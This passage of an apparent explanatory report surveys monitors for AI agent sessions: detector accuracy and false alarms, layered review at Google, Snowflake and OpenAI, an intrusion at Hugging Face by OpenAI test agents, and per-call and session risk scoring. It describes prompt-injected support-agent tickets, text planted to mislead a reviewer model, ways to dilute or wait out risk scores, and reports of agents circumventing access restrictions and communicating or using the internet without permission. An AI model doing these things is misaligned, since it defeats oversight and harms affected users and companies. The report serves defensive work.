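The detector is Qwen3-4B, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on this data. Fine-tuning raised its macro-F1 for distinguishing normal and damaged sessions from 70.4% to 81.8%, and the share of cases in which it found the faulty step from 5.5% to 53.8%. A faulty step counted as found only if the model gave the exact step and a roughly matching description of the error. The team required the description because models could reach about 71.5% on position alone, often by guessing.

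When trained only on the other four subjects, TrajAD achieved a macro-F1 of 83.1% on household tasks, almost the same as when its training included them (83.8%). However, it found the faulty step in only 38.3% of cases, down from 52.5%. Its ability to detect that something is wrong seems to carry over to new kinds of tasks better than its ability to locate the error.

TrajAD might also partly learn to recognise the style of the language model that wrote everything after the fault in the damaged sessions, since the normal sessions kept their original endings. Rewriting the endings of some undamaged sessions would test this. The team set aside 10% of the sessions from each task for testing, which doesn't by itself stop a damaged session from being in the test set while its original is in the training set.

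TrajAD is better suited to detecting malfunctions in the support agent than attacks on it. Its training data included the kind of loop that occurs when an agent repeats a failing search. In session A, the agent reads an instruction and carries it out competently, with no obvious error of execution, and the published tests don't show whether TrajAD would flag the session.

### A trace classifier with a 66.7% false positive rate

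Zavrak also mentions a detector that flagged 66.7% of benign sessions, and lists it as using XGBoost or random forest. But the original paper, *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026), describes fine-tuning a security language model with eight billion parameters to read OpenTelemetry traces. The training set had 80,851 examples, including 35,026 synthetic traces, though the main training run covered only about 15% of them.

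The model correctly answered 74% of 70 multiple-choice questions about security but did badly on actual traces. Del Rosario gave it 15 malicious and 15 benign traces and asked it to label each one benign, suspicious or malicious. It labeled 10 of the benign traces malicious (66.7%), but only 9 of the malicious ones (60%).

The 66.7% understates the false alarms, because the model also labelled the remaining five benign traces suspicious. It labelled six malicious traces suspicious too and didn't call any trace benign, so an operator who reviewed everything suspicious or worse would have had to review all 30. However, the rate is based on only 15 benign traces. With 10 out of 15, the true rate could plausibly be between about 38% and 88%.

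One of the false alarms resembles session C. An agent queried a database, generated a PDF and emailed the report, and the model classified this as data exfiltration. It also flagged an agent that checked disk usage and logged the result.

Del Rosario blames the training data, which he estimates to be 90% about attacks. That figure is hard to reconcile with his list of sources, since about 24% of the examples concern general helpfulness and factual accuracy. His explanation may still be right, because those examples aren't traces of agents at work. The model had seen few ordinary workflows and may have learned that any series of tool calls is suspicious. Telling the model that most business workflows are harmless, and giving an example of one, changed none of the scores.

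### What each design needs

None of these detectors needs access to the internals of the agent's model, but some others do. MindGuard, which Zavrak describes as the closest earlier work on MCP, uses the model's attention weights, internal values that indicate how strongly one part of a text influenced another. A company that rents its model through an API normally can't obtain these weights. TrajAD requires less access, but its input includes the thoughts the agent writes before each action, which not every model provider reveals.

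| Design | Examples needed | What it reads | Work per session | Tested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak's classifiers | labelled benign and attacked sessions | tool names, arguments, responses | one small embedding model and a classifier | after the session |
| TraceAegis | sessions known to be normal | the same, plus their order | a language model compares conditions | on recorded sessions |
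| TrajAD | sessions with a known faulty step | the agent's thoughts, actions and responses | a 4-billion-parameter model at each check | on recorded sessions, though designed to run during them |
| Del Rosario's model | labelled traces | OpenTelemetry traces | an 8-billion-parameter model | on recorded traces |

Labelling sessions is the most demanding part of Zavrak's approach. GAT reached an AUROC of 0.944 with all the labelled RAS-Eval sessions, but only 0.800 with a tenth of them. Zavrak tried to reduce the number of labels needed by first training on benign sessions alone, but with a tenth of the labels this lowered the AUROC to 0.686. TraceAegis needs no attack labels, and TrajAD produces its labels automatically, but an operator still has to find normal sessions first.

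Zavrak's detector probably takes the least compute to run, because it needs no large language model and can reuse the embeddings of repeated calls. It is also the least able to prevent harm, since it scores only finished sessions. The structural check in TraceAegis could in principle run earlier, as soon as an unfamiliar sequence appears.

TrajAD is the only one of the four whose design includes early intervention. It reads the session so far at fixed intervals, and if it finds a fault, the agent returns to the step before the fault and tries again. But the tests used finished sessions, so they don't show how well TrajAD judges an unfinished one.

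The interval between checks also matters. Each check rereads the session from the start, so checking session A after each of its 14 calls would mean reading 105 calls in total. Checking after every fifth call would reduce this to 15, but the last check would come after the tenth call. By then the agent had already read nine customer records, and no check would cover the email before it was sent.

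## Layered review and the problem of false alarms

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions, and 10 of them are harmful. A detector that flags 90% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones would catch nine of the 10 but also raise about 1,000 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, would be about 0.9%, so anyone who investigated all the alerts would clear about 111 harmless sessions for each harmful one they found.

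Published detectors can do worse. At the detection and false-alarm rates that Zavrak's XGBoost classifier achieved on RAS-Eval, the company would get nine true alarms and about 7,100 false ones.

A second, more careful check on the flagged sessions can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones:

| Sessions | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
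|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first check | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the second check | about 8 | about 50 | 14% |

People then have about 58 sessions to investigate instead of 1,009. But the second check also drops some true alarms, so the two checks together catch 81% of harmful sessions instead of 90%.

### Why the false positive rate matters most

If *r* is the share of all sessions that are harmful, *d* is the share of harmful sessions that the detector flags, and *f* is its false positive rate, then:

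precision = (*r* × *d*) / (*r* × *d* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

For the first check, this is (0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01), or 0.9%. For two checks in a row, *d* becomes *d*₁ × *d*₂ and *f* becomes *f*₁ × *f*₂.

Catching more harmful sessions barely changes the precision because they are so rare. A detector that caught all 10 would still have a precision of only 1%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the precision to 8.3%. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one false alarm in 11,000 harmless sessions.

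Even if a detector raised no false alarms in testing, the company would need about 33,000 harmless sessions to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate was below one in 11,000, and each of Zavrak's tests had only 121.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) analyzes this problem for computer networks. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of interpreting a test result without considering how rare the condition is. In one of the article's examples, a medical test is right 99% of the time and the disease affects one person in 10,000, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

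Axelsson then considers a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day that affect 10 records each. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

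People's tolerance for false alarms is less certain. Axelsson knew of no experiments on false alarms in intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most people would lose faith in an alarm long before half of its warnings were false. Axelsson also suspected that a security officer would learn to ignore a detector whose alarms were mostly false, even if there were few enough to investigate them all.

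The support agent could easily cause that problem. At 100 sessions a day, it would take almost three years to complete 100,000. The first check would raise about one false alarm a day, which is little work, but a real alarm would come only about every 111 days. By then, the person checking the alerts might be closing them after a glance.

False alarms create a dilemma, because acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma and proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative way to respond to alarms. Most agent monitoring systems instead add more checks before an alert reaches a person.

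### Checks that make the same mistakes

The table assumes that the two checks make independent errors, so that the second check keeps 5% of harmless sessions whether or not the first check flagged them. Their errors are probably not independent, because the harmless sessions that the first check flags are the strange ones, such as session C with its 12 customer reads, and they may look suspicious to the second check for the same reason.

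If the second check kept 30% of the false alarms, about 300 would remain and the precision would be 2.6% instead of 14%. The checks can also miss the same attacks. For example, two checks based on the number of customer records read would both miss a thief who reads one record per session.

A company can avoid assuming that two checks make errors independently by testing the second check on sessions the first has flagged. It can also make their errors less similar by giving the second check different evidence. If the first check counts calls, the second might read the text or look up who requested the work. Asking a larger model to judge the same counts would probably help much less.

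### Google's three layers

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection reviews sessions in three layers. Statistical tests and small machine-learning models first scan all traffic for unusual sessions. A language model then reads the flagged sessions and explains its verdict on each in plain language. For cases that need a closer look, a third layer analyses individual tool calls, including how their parameters changed during the session.

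According to Google Cloud, the layers balance coverage against cost. If it costs two cents to have a language model read a session, reading all 100,000 sessions in the example would cost $2,000, while reading only the 1,009 that the first check flags would cost about $20.

Help Net Security describes one of Google's examples, an inventory agent with a tool called list_inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly from different starting points until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The calls may produce no errors and break no explicit rule. The first layer flags the session because the calls are numerous and repetitive. The language model then reviews the exchange and classifies it as systematic copying of the catalogue.

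The resulting alert has "critical" severity and a probability of 95%. It includes recommendations to limit or block the user's access to the tool, add a permission check for bulk access, and set up alerts for similar requests.

The example explains how the layers work, but it doesn't establish that the user did anything wrong, because someone preparing for a stocktake could make the same requests. If the 95% is the confidence score that Google Cloud defines as the likelihood that a session contains a "true anomaly", it doesn't establish wrongdoing either, because a stocktake may well be a true anomaly. Neither Google Cloud's overview nor Help Net Security's article reports how often the verdicts are right.

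Google sorts findings into five categories. Four come from a list of agent risks published by OWASP, a software security organisation: tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, cascading failures and rogue agents. The fifth is resource exhaustion, which includes the inventory finding. Session A would count as tool misuse, because that category includes indirect prompt injection. A support agent that kept repeating a failed search would count as a cascading failure, because that category includes endless loops.

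The first layer limits what the others can find, because the language model examines only flagged sessions. If the first layer judged each session separately, it would probably flag none of the 40 sessions in case B, because each contains only three ordinary customer reads. Even a very good language model would then miss them, since it would never see them.

Sessions A and C, by contrast, would probably reach the language model because of their 12 reads. The model could find the planted instruction in session A and the support lead's request in session C if the operator had recorded their content.

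It would still need to be told that support leads may request such reads after an outage. Google is working on a way for customers to describe anomalies specific to their business in plain language, combine these descriptions with fixed rules, and test them on past traffic. The support agent's operator could use this to permit bulk reads that a lead requests during an outage. Confirmation of the outage should come from the company's own systems, since anyone could write a ticket claiming one.

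### Snowflake's review of 610 flagged sessions

Snowflake has published one of the few accounts of what people found when they investigated such alerts. Its detector looks mainly for users who direct agents towards hacking or other unauthorised aims. It has a triage stage that selects items and a separate stage that judges them. Snowflake ran it on a fixed set of internal data and reviewed 610 flagged sessions:

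| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

The precision was therefore 3.4%, or at most 8.0% if every candidate and unresolved case were real. The reviewers went through 29 sessions for each one they confirmed. If a review took 15 minutes, each confirmed case would have taken more than seven hours.

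Much of the employees' authorised work, such as checking permissions, troubleshooting systems and carrying out defensive security reviews, involved the same actions as an attack. Snowflake found that neither the technique nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for knowing the context. It now plans to put the session's owner, authorisation, requested scope and effects at the top of the evidence before anyone escalates a case.

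The 21 confirmed sessions included blocked attempts as well as actions that had an effect, so a confirmed session did not necessarily cause damage. Some involved deliberate misuse by users, while in others the agent did more than the user seemed to have asked for.

Snowflake says the results don't represent production accuracy. The detector selected the sessions, the reviewers used conservative criteria, and 26 cases were unresolved. The data also came from inside a technology company, where security work is presumably more common than among the users of a support agent. A company with less security work might get fewer false alarms from the same detector.

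The review covered only flagged sessions, so it can't show how many harmful sessions the detector missed. It also doesn't give the false positive rate, which depends on how many harmless sessions the detector examined in total. 561 false alarms would be a rate of 5.6% among 10,000 harmless sessions, but 0.056% among a million. Snowflake doesn't report that total or how many sessions each stage removed.

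Snowflake also mentions 98.2% accuracy in connection with fast models it wants to use in the next phase, but it doesn't describe the test. Accuracy alone isn't very informative when harm is rare. In the example at the start of this section, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its employees use, and its alerts are much rarer. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that a monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's language models, reviews each session within 30 minutes after it ends. The monitor checks for actions that conflict with the user's intent or with company rules, assigns a category and a severity, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers.

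Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, or roughly seven a day, and no real conversation triggered the highest severity. Assuming 20 million sessions with one conversation each, about one in 20,000 triggered a moderate alert.

That is a rate of 0.005%. A false positive rate that low would reduce the 1,000 false alarms in the opening example to five. But the comparison is rough, because many of the 1,000 alerts came from employees who were testing the system, and IT Brief UK doesn't report how many of the rest were justified. A detector can also get a low alert rate by missing harmful sessions, so the figure means little unless we know how many the monitor caught.

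OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and it found other incidents that might have gone unnoticed. This is encouraging, but employees tend to report what they can see, so they and the monitor might both miss an agent that quietly copied a file.

The number of reports also matters, and the article doesn't give it. If employees had made 10 reports, a monitor that missed a quarter of such cases would still have caught all 10 about one time in 18. OpenAI says it can't yet measure the miss rate on real work with confidence.

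The monitor achieved a perfect score in a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several respects. OpenAI can also give the monitor the agent's private reasoning along with the messages, tool calls and outputs, an advantage many companies lack. Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from custom or local setups, was outside the monitor's coverage, but 0.1% of 20 million sessions would be 20,000.

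Some of the alerts led to changes in how the agents worked. In one case, an agent kept trying to get around an access restriction, and OpenAI found that the wording of its instructions to the agent had encouraged this. Changing the wording made similar incidents less common but didn't eliminate them. A reviewer who had only marked the alert as true or false would have missed the cause.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

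In July 2026, Hugging Face had to detect agents that belonged to somebody else, using only the records of its own systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes a detection system that uses a language model to separate real security signals from daily noise. Correlating several signals revealed the intrusion. Combining signals can also reduce false alarms considerably. If three unrelated signals each occurred on 1% of harmless days, all three would occur together on one harmless day in a million. In practice, though, signals are often related, and a software upgrade might set off all three.

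The attackers moved through several internal clusters of computers over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The company doesn't say how long the original alert waited, but the change suggests it wanted a faster response.

Hugging Face then used language model agents to analyse the attackers' log, which had more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. A person who spent 30 seconds on each event would have needed about 142 hours to read the log once. Hugging Face says its analysis took hours instead of days, but doesn't report how it checked the agents' conclusions.

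Hugging Face first tried commercial models through their providers' APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. Hugging Face ran it on its own computers, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

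Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident. This requires suitable models to remain available. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Trump administration was then considering a ban on open-source models.

When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it didn't know which model had powered the agents, and OpenAI didn't yet know that the agents were its own. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from an OpenAI conference presentation. On 16 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected it. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found during an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attackers had used them.

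On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had driven the intrusion at Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's investigation had begun only the day before, when a security alert flagged unusual activity, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its own systems.

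Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet when they weren't supposed to. OpenAI later acknowledged that the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July didn't realise how significant the May findings were.

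More detectors might not have fixed that problem, because people had already seen some of the behaviour. An alert system also has to send related observations to the same investigator, even when different teams made them weeks apart.

### What a language model adds as a reviewer

A language model's main advantage over a statistical check is that it can read a session and connect its parts. In session A, it could identify that the ticket came from one customer, that the agent then read records belonging to 12 customers, and that the ticket contained an instruction to email them. In session C, it could find the support lead's request and confirm that the email went to the lead.

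The model can also explain its verdict, which makes a human reviewer's job easier if they can check the explanation. "Suspicious data access" is little help, but a reviewer can verify "the ticket is a request for 12 records and the agent sent them to an outside address" in a minute if it links to the relevant calls. Snowflake gives each event an identifier so that reviewers can go straight from a finding to the original record. When its software splits a long session, the parts overlap slightly so that the model doesn't lose context at the breaks.

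A clear explanation can still be wrong, and even GPT-5.4 misjudged many of the sessions in ATBench. TraceAegis also raised far more false alarms with some language models than with others, so an operator who switches to a cheaper model would need to repeat the tests, even if the detector's instructions stay the same.

The question given to the model also matters. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later account of the intrusion, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It was looking for answers that would help it pass a test. A model asked whether the agent had malicious intent might have cleared it. It would have been better to ask whether anyone at Hugging Face had authorised the access.

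The trace may not contain the information needed to answer even the right question. If the support lead had requested session C by phone, the log would show 12 customer reads with no apparent reason. A model that had to choose between "harmful" and "harmless" could only guess. It would be better to let the model request more context, as Snowflake's human reviewers can, and then pass the case to someone who can call the lead.

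### Planted text and refused reviews

A reviewer that reads the content of a session also reads whatever an attacker has planted there. In session A, this includes the ticket that hijacked the support agent. The ticket could also contain text aimed at the reviewer, such as a statement that the company had approved the export. Such text would not affect a classifier that only counts customer reads.

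The risk is probably greater if the reviewer and the agent are the same model, because an instruction that misled one might mislead the other. Using different models could make their mistakes less similar, though many models are vulnerable to the same kinds of text.

The operator can limit the damage by giving the reviewer model no tools, so that a successful injection can change a verdict but can't send an email or delete a log. The operator can also prevent the model from overriding the statistical findings. For example, a fixed rule could require a person to check every session with 12 customer reads and an email to an outside address, whatever the model concludes. This would create more work, but an attacker could no longer get such a session dismissed by manipulating the model.

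Refusals are another problem that occurs mostly with harmful sessions. As Hugging Face discovered, a hosted model may decline to read attack commands. If the monitoring software treated a refusal as "nothing found", it would discard the sessions with the most obvious signs of an attack. It should treat a refusal as a failure, as Snowflake's system does with conversion errors. It should then pass the session to a person or another model.

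A reviewer model that handles ordinary customer complaints may still refuse to review a session that contains a working exploit. Operators can test for this by giving the model old attack logs before they rely on it.

### Checking the sessions that nobody flagged

People who review only alerts learn about false alarms but not about missed harmful sessions. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions as well is unlikely to find the missed ones when harm is rare. After the first check in the opening example, one harmful session remains among about 99,000 unflagged ones. A reviewer who read 1,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

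Adding known harmful sessions is more practical. The support agent's operator could plant instructions in 50 test tickets, using invented customers and an email address that the operator controls, and count how many of the resulting sessions each layer flags. If the statistical check caught 45 and the language model kept 40 of those, the operator would know that the check had missed five and the model had wrongly dismissed another five.

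Reviewers shouldn't know which sessions are tests, or they may examine those sessions more carefully. The operator should also remove the tests before calculating precision. Adding alerts from 40 test sessions to the eight true and 50 false alarms in the opening example would raise the apparent precision from 14% to 49%.

If the layers together caught 40 of 50 test attacks (80%), the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. More tests would narrow this range, but only for the kinds of attack the operator had thought to include.

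## Scoring each action and adding up risk over a session

A detector can score each tool call separately or add up risk over the session so far. Each of the 12 customer reads in session A looks routine by itself, so a detector that scores calls separately finds little suspicious until the email to an outside address. A running total grows with every read, but it also grows in session C, where the support lead has a good reason for the same 12 reads.

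### Scoring one call

A risk score for one call can use what Surapani and colleagues want an authorization check to consider: the operation, its target and arguments, whose authority it uses, and where the content behind it came from. It can also include how far the call departs from the agent's habits. For the final emails in sessions A and C, the inputs are:

| Input | Email in session A | Email in session C |
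|---|---|---|
| Operation | sends a message | sends a message |
| Resource | 12 customers' records | 12 customers' records |
| Arguments | an outside address | the support lead's address |
| Untrusted text | a ticket supplied the address | none |
| Delegation | no employee asked for the email | the support lead asked for it |
| Departure from habit | follows 12 reads | follows 12 reads |

The software can then allow the call, allow it with a warning, hold it for a further check, or block it.

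*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) defines the inputs and outputs of a program that checks calls before they run. An action is a record of the call's type, tool name, description, parameters, raw content and time, with an optional session identifier. The evaluator takes the action and the session's history and returns a verdict, a risk level, a confidence between 0 and 1, and an explanation. The four verdicts are allow, warn, block and review (which corresponds to a hold), and the five risk levels range from "none" to "critical". The action record has no separate field for who requested the call or where its arguments came from, which are two of the clearest differences between the emails in the table.

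AgentTrust is mainly useful for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. It rewrites disguised commands in plainer forms, compares every version with 42 risk patterns and 170 rules, and keeps the most severe result, so rewriting can't hide a danger found in the original command. An optional language model judges ambiguous cases. If no rule or pattern matches, AgentTrust allows the action by default, so the support agent's reads of customer data would probably pass unless the operator wrote rules for them.

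On 300 test scenarios, AgentTrust gave the expected verdict in 95.0% of cases and the expected risk level in 73.7%. Yang both built the system and labelled the scenarios. On another 630 scenarios, its verdicts were 96.7% accurate, but whenever a scenario exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test, so he doesn't present the 96.7% as a result on unseen cases.

### What a tool can do and what a request makes it do

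A tool that runs shell commands is powerful, but using it to list local files is harmless. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *STARS*, distinguish capability risk, which depends on what a tool can do in general, from activation risk, which depends on the current request and the session so far. They estimate capability risk from the tool's permissions, description and origin. With the default settings, their formula for activation risk is:

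*R* = *b* + 0.25 × *g* × *c*, limited to the range 0 to 1

Here *b* measures risky intent in the request and sensitive arguments in the call. The context score *c* covers how trustworthy earlier tool responses were, how much risk has built up over the session, and whether untrusted data flow into an action such as sending a message. The gate *g* reduces the effect of *c* when the tool doesn't fit the request. That is questionable for detecting injections, because a planted instruction often makes an agent use a tool its task doesn't call for. Even with the gate fully open, the context can add at most 0.25 to the score.

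STARS rescales capability risk and activation risk and combines them in a weighted average. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 450 calls, 164 of them dangerous, involving indirect prompt injection, an attack type absent from the training data. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across thresholds and would be about 0.36 for a random ranking. The combined score reached 0.439, compared with 0.405 for activation risk alone and 0.380 for the best static scanner. Capability risk alone scored 0.339, slightly worse than random.

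A person reviewing the 45 calls with the highest combined scores would find 25 of the 164 dangerous ones, compared with about 16 if they reviewed 45 calls chosen at random. On a separate test with familiar types of attack, reviewing the top tenth of calls found about nine of 76 dangerous ones, whether the ranking used the combined score or capability risk alone.

The combined score's better ranking also came with worse calibration, meaning its scores matched the actual level of risk less closely. On the familiar attacks, its average calibration error was 0.277, compared with 0.216 for activation risk alone. This matters when an operator sets a fixed threshold for blocking. With one pair of thresholds, STARS caught 52% of malicious calls in the injection test but wrongly blocked 34% of harmless ones. With another, it blocked no harmless calls but caught only 16% of malicious ones. Zhang and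 colleagues recommend the score mainly for deciding which calls to review, which seems right given these results.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Scoring each call in isolation, even perfectly, can miss harm that arises from a combination of calls. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent includes some of it in a budget report, and a sales agent emails the report to a customer. Each step is ordinary for the agent that takes it, but together they send payroll data outside the company.

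Chen and colleagues list three kinds of risk that a session-level check should cover:

- Data from a protected source reach a place where they shouldn't go, possibly through several agents.
- An agent uses a tool or operation outside its role.
- An action has a large direct effect, such as a payment or a deletion.

The payroll case belongs to the first kind, which depends most on the session's history. Checking a single call can often catch the other two kinds.

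OpenAgentFlow converts actions from different agents and interfaces into a common format and checks each one before it takes effect. It keeps the session's history outside the agents, so it doesn't have to rely on their accounts of where data came from. For example, it can recognise a phone number from a contact list when the number later appears in a calendar note or an email, but only if it observed the agent looking the number up.

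On 1,220 public test cases, OpenAgentFlow caught 96.6% of unsafe actions and wrongly intervened in 2.0% of safe cases. If that false alarm rate applied independently to every call, a harmless session with six calls would have about an 11% chance of at least one false alarm.

AgentTrust has a narrower method called RiskChain, which checks for seven dangerous sequences. In one, the agent reads sensitive data, encodes it and sends it outside. Other calls can come between these steps, and an alert requires only a set minimum number of matching steps. The agent in Session A reads and sends data but doesn't encode it, so an alert would depend on that minimum and on whether the pattern counts customer records as sensitive. In Yang's published algorithm, an alert raises the risk level but no step then updates the verdict, although his example of such a chain ends in a block.

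Harm can also add up without any data moving. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a planted log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent is authorized to restart it, and one restart may be sensible, but repeated restarts can keep the service unavailable. Counting restarts would reveal this, but tracing data would not. Surapani and colleagues call limits on such accumulation "aggregation bounds" and name them as one of the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

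### Sessions A and C, call by call

To compare the two approaches, suppose the support agent's operator assigns points to each call. A search scores 0, a customer read 1 and an email 2. A call gets 1 extra point if untrusted text supplied its arguments, and an email gets 4 extra points if it goes to an outside address that doesn't belong to the customer on the ticket. In session A, the ticket names the 12 customers and the email address. In session C, the customers come from the company's own outage list.

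| Call | A, this call | A, total | C, this call | C, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Customer read | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Customer read | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 4. Customer read | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 5. Customer read | 2 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 6. Customer read | 2 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 7. Customer read | 2 | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| 8. Customer read | 2 | 14 | 1 | 7 |
| 9. Customer read | 2 | 16 | 1 | 8 |
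| 10. Customer read | 2 | 18 | 1 | 9 |
| 11. Customer read | 2 | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| 12. Customer read | 2 | 22 | 1 | 11 |
| 13. Customer read | 2 | 24 | 1 | 12 |
| 14. Email | 7 | 31 | 2 | 14 |

A rule that holds any call that scores 5 or more points stops the email in session A and holds nothing in session C. That would be a good result here, because the records haven't yet left the company. If reading the records were the harm, the rule would act too late.

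A rule that holds any call that would take the total above 10 stops session A at its sixth customer read, well before the email, but it also stops session C at its eleventh read. Raising the limit to 14 would let session C continue and stop session A at its eighth read.

These results depend on the extra point for untrusted text. If the software couldn't trace the customer names to the ticket, both sessions would have 12 points after 13 calls, and only the email would separate them.

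### Maxima, sums and decay

If *s*ₜ is the score of call *t*, there are three simple ways to calculate a session's score after that call:

- Maximum: *M*ₜ is the highest score so far.
- Sum: *S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ
- Sum with decay: *D*ₜ = γ × *D*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ, where γ is between 0 and 1

Using a session's maximum action score as its risk score suits actions that are dangerous by themselves, such as deleting a database. It doesn't account for repetition, so 1,000 reads of customer records score the same as one.

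The sum grows when risky actions are repeated, but also over long, harmless sessions. A coding agent that makes 300 calls worth 0.1 points each would reach 30, almost the same as session A. Dividing by the number of calls would fix this but let an attacker dilute the score by adding low-risk calls. Session A averages 2.2 points per call, but 20 extra searches would lower that to 0.9, below session C's 1.0.

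Decay gives old calls less weight. With γ = 0.9 and a limit of 10, session A exceeds the limit at its seventh customer read, while session C never gets above 8.5. But an attacker who can make the agent run seven harmless searches between reads cuts the accumulated score by about half each time. If the score decays with time instead of calls, the attacker only has to wait. Decay therefore works poorly for lasting harm such as data theft, because the attacker still has a record that was read an hour ago.

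### Limits from the request and from past runs

RATION, developed at Perplexity with researchers from Purdue and Rutgers, keeps a separate count for each quantity and compares it with a limit chosen for the task, rather than combining risks into one score. The idea of comparing measured risk with a limit when deciding on access goes back to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. Du and colleagues found few working systems based on it, however.

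Before a task starts, a language model assigns the request to a category, such as "order maintenance", and extracts any limits the user stated. Past runs of similar tasks supply the remaining limits:

| Rule | Where it comes from | Example | If a call breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted values | the user's request | send only to a named address | block |
| Limit per call | the user's request | at most $200 per transfer | block |
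| Total limit | the user's request | at most three emails | block |
| Tool list | past runs | only calendar tools for scheduling | block |
| Behavioural thresholds | past runs | at most 17,000 tokens | hold and ask the agent to reconsider |

The tool list contains every tool that appeared in past runs of the same category. The three behavioural thresholds cover the total number of calls, the number of calls that change data or contact an outside party, and the number of tokens (the units of text a language model processes). Each threshold is the 95th percentile of past runs.

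During the task, a program with fixed rules checks every call before it runs, without using a language model. If a call breaks one of the first four rules in the table, the program blocks it and tells the agent which rule the call broke. If a call exceeds a behavioural threshold, the program holds it, prompts the agent to reread the user's request, and multiplies the threshold by 1.5. The agent can then drop the call or propose it again.

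The different responses make sense because an email to an unauthorised address contradicts the request, while a large number of calls may only mean the task is difficult. But a behavioural threshold can't stop an agent that keeps repeating a call after being asked to reconsider. Suppose tasks in one category rarely involve more than two calls that change something, and a planted instruction makes the agent restart a service 100 times. RATION would hold the third call and raise the threshold to 3, then hold the fourth and raise it to 4.5. It would ask the agent to reconsider 10 times, and if the agent never changed its mind, it would complete all 100 restarts. A limit stated by the user, such as "restart it once", would block the second restart however often the agent proposed it.

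The customer reads in session A also wouldn't push RATION's default counts past its behavioural thresholds, unless the session used an unusual number of tokens. The session's 14 calls don't exceed the 95th percentile, and reading a record doesn't change data.

The operator could add a count of customer reads, with the usual threshold of 3. RATION would then prompt the agent to reconsider at the fourth, fifth, seventh and eleventh reads in both sessions. In session C, the agent could confirm each time that the support lead had asked for the records. In session A, the outcome would depend on whether rereading the task made the agent abandon the planted instruction.

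Rereading may not help in session A, because RATION treats the user's request as trusted and that session began with a ticket. If the software treated the ticket as the request, it could record the attacker's address as a permitted recipient. The support agent would need a standing instruction from its operator, such as "reply only to the customer on the ticket". In session C, the support lead's request could replace that instruction and authorise the email.

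### Results on four benchmarks

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four sets of agent tasks with injected instructions. The largest, DTap, covers 14 fields, including customer service, finance and programming. An attack succeeds if the agent achieves the attacker's goal, even if it also completes the user's task.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
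|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

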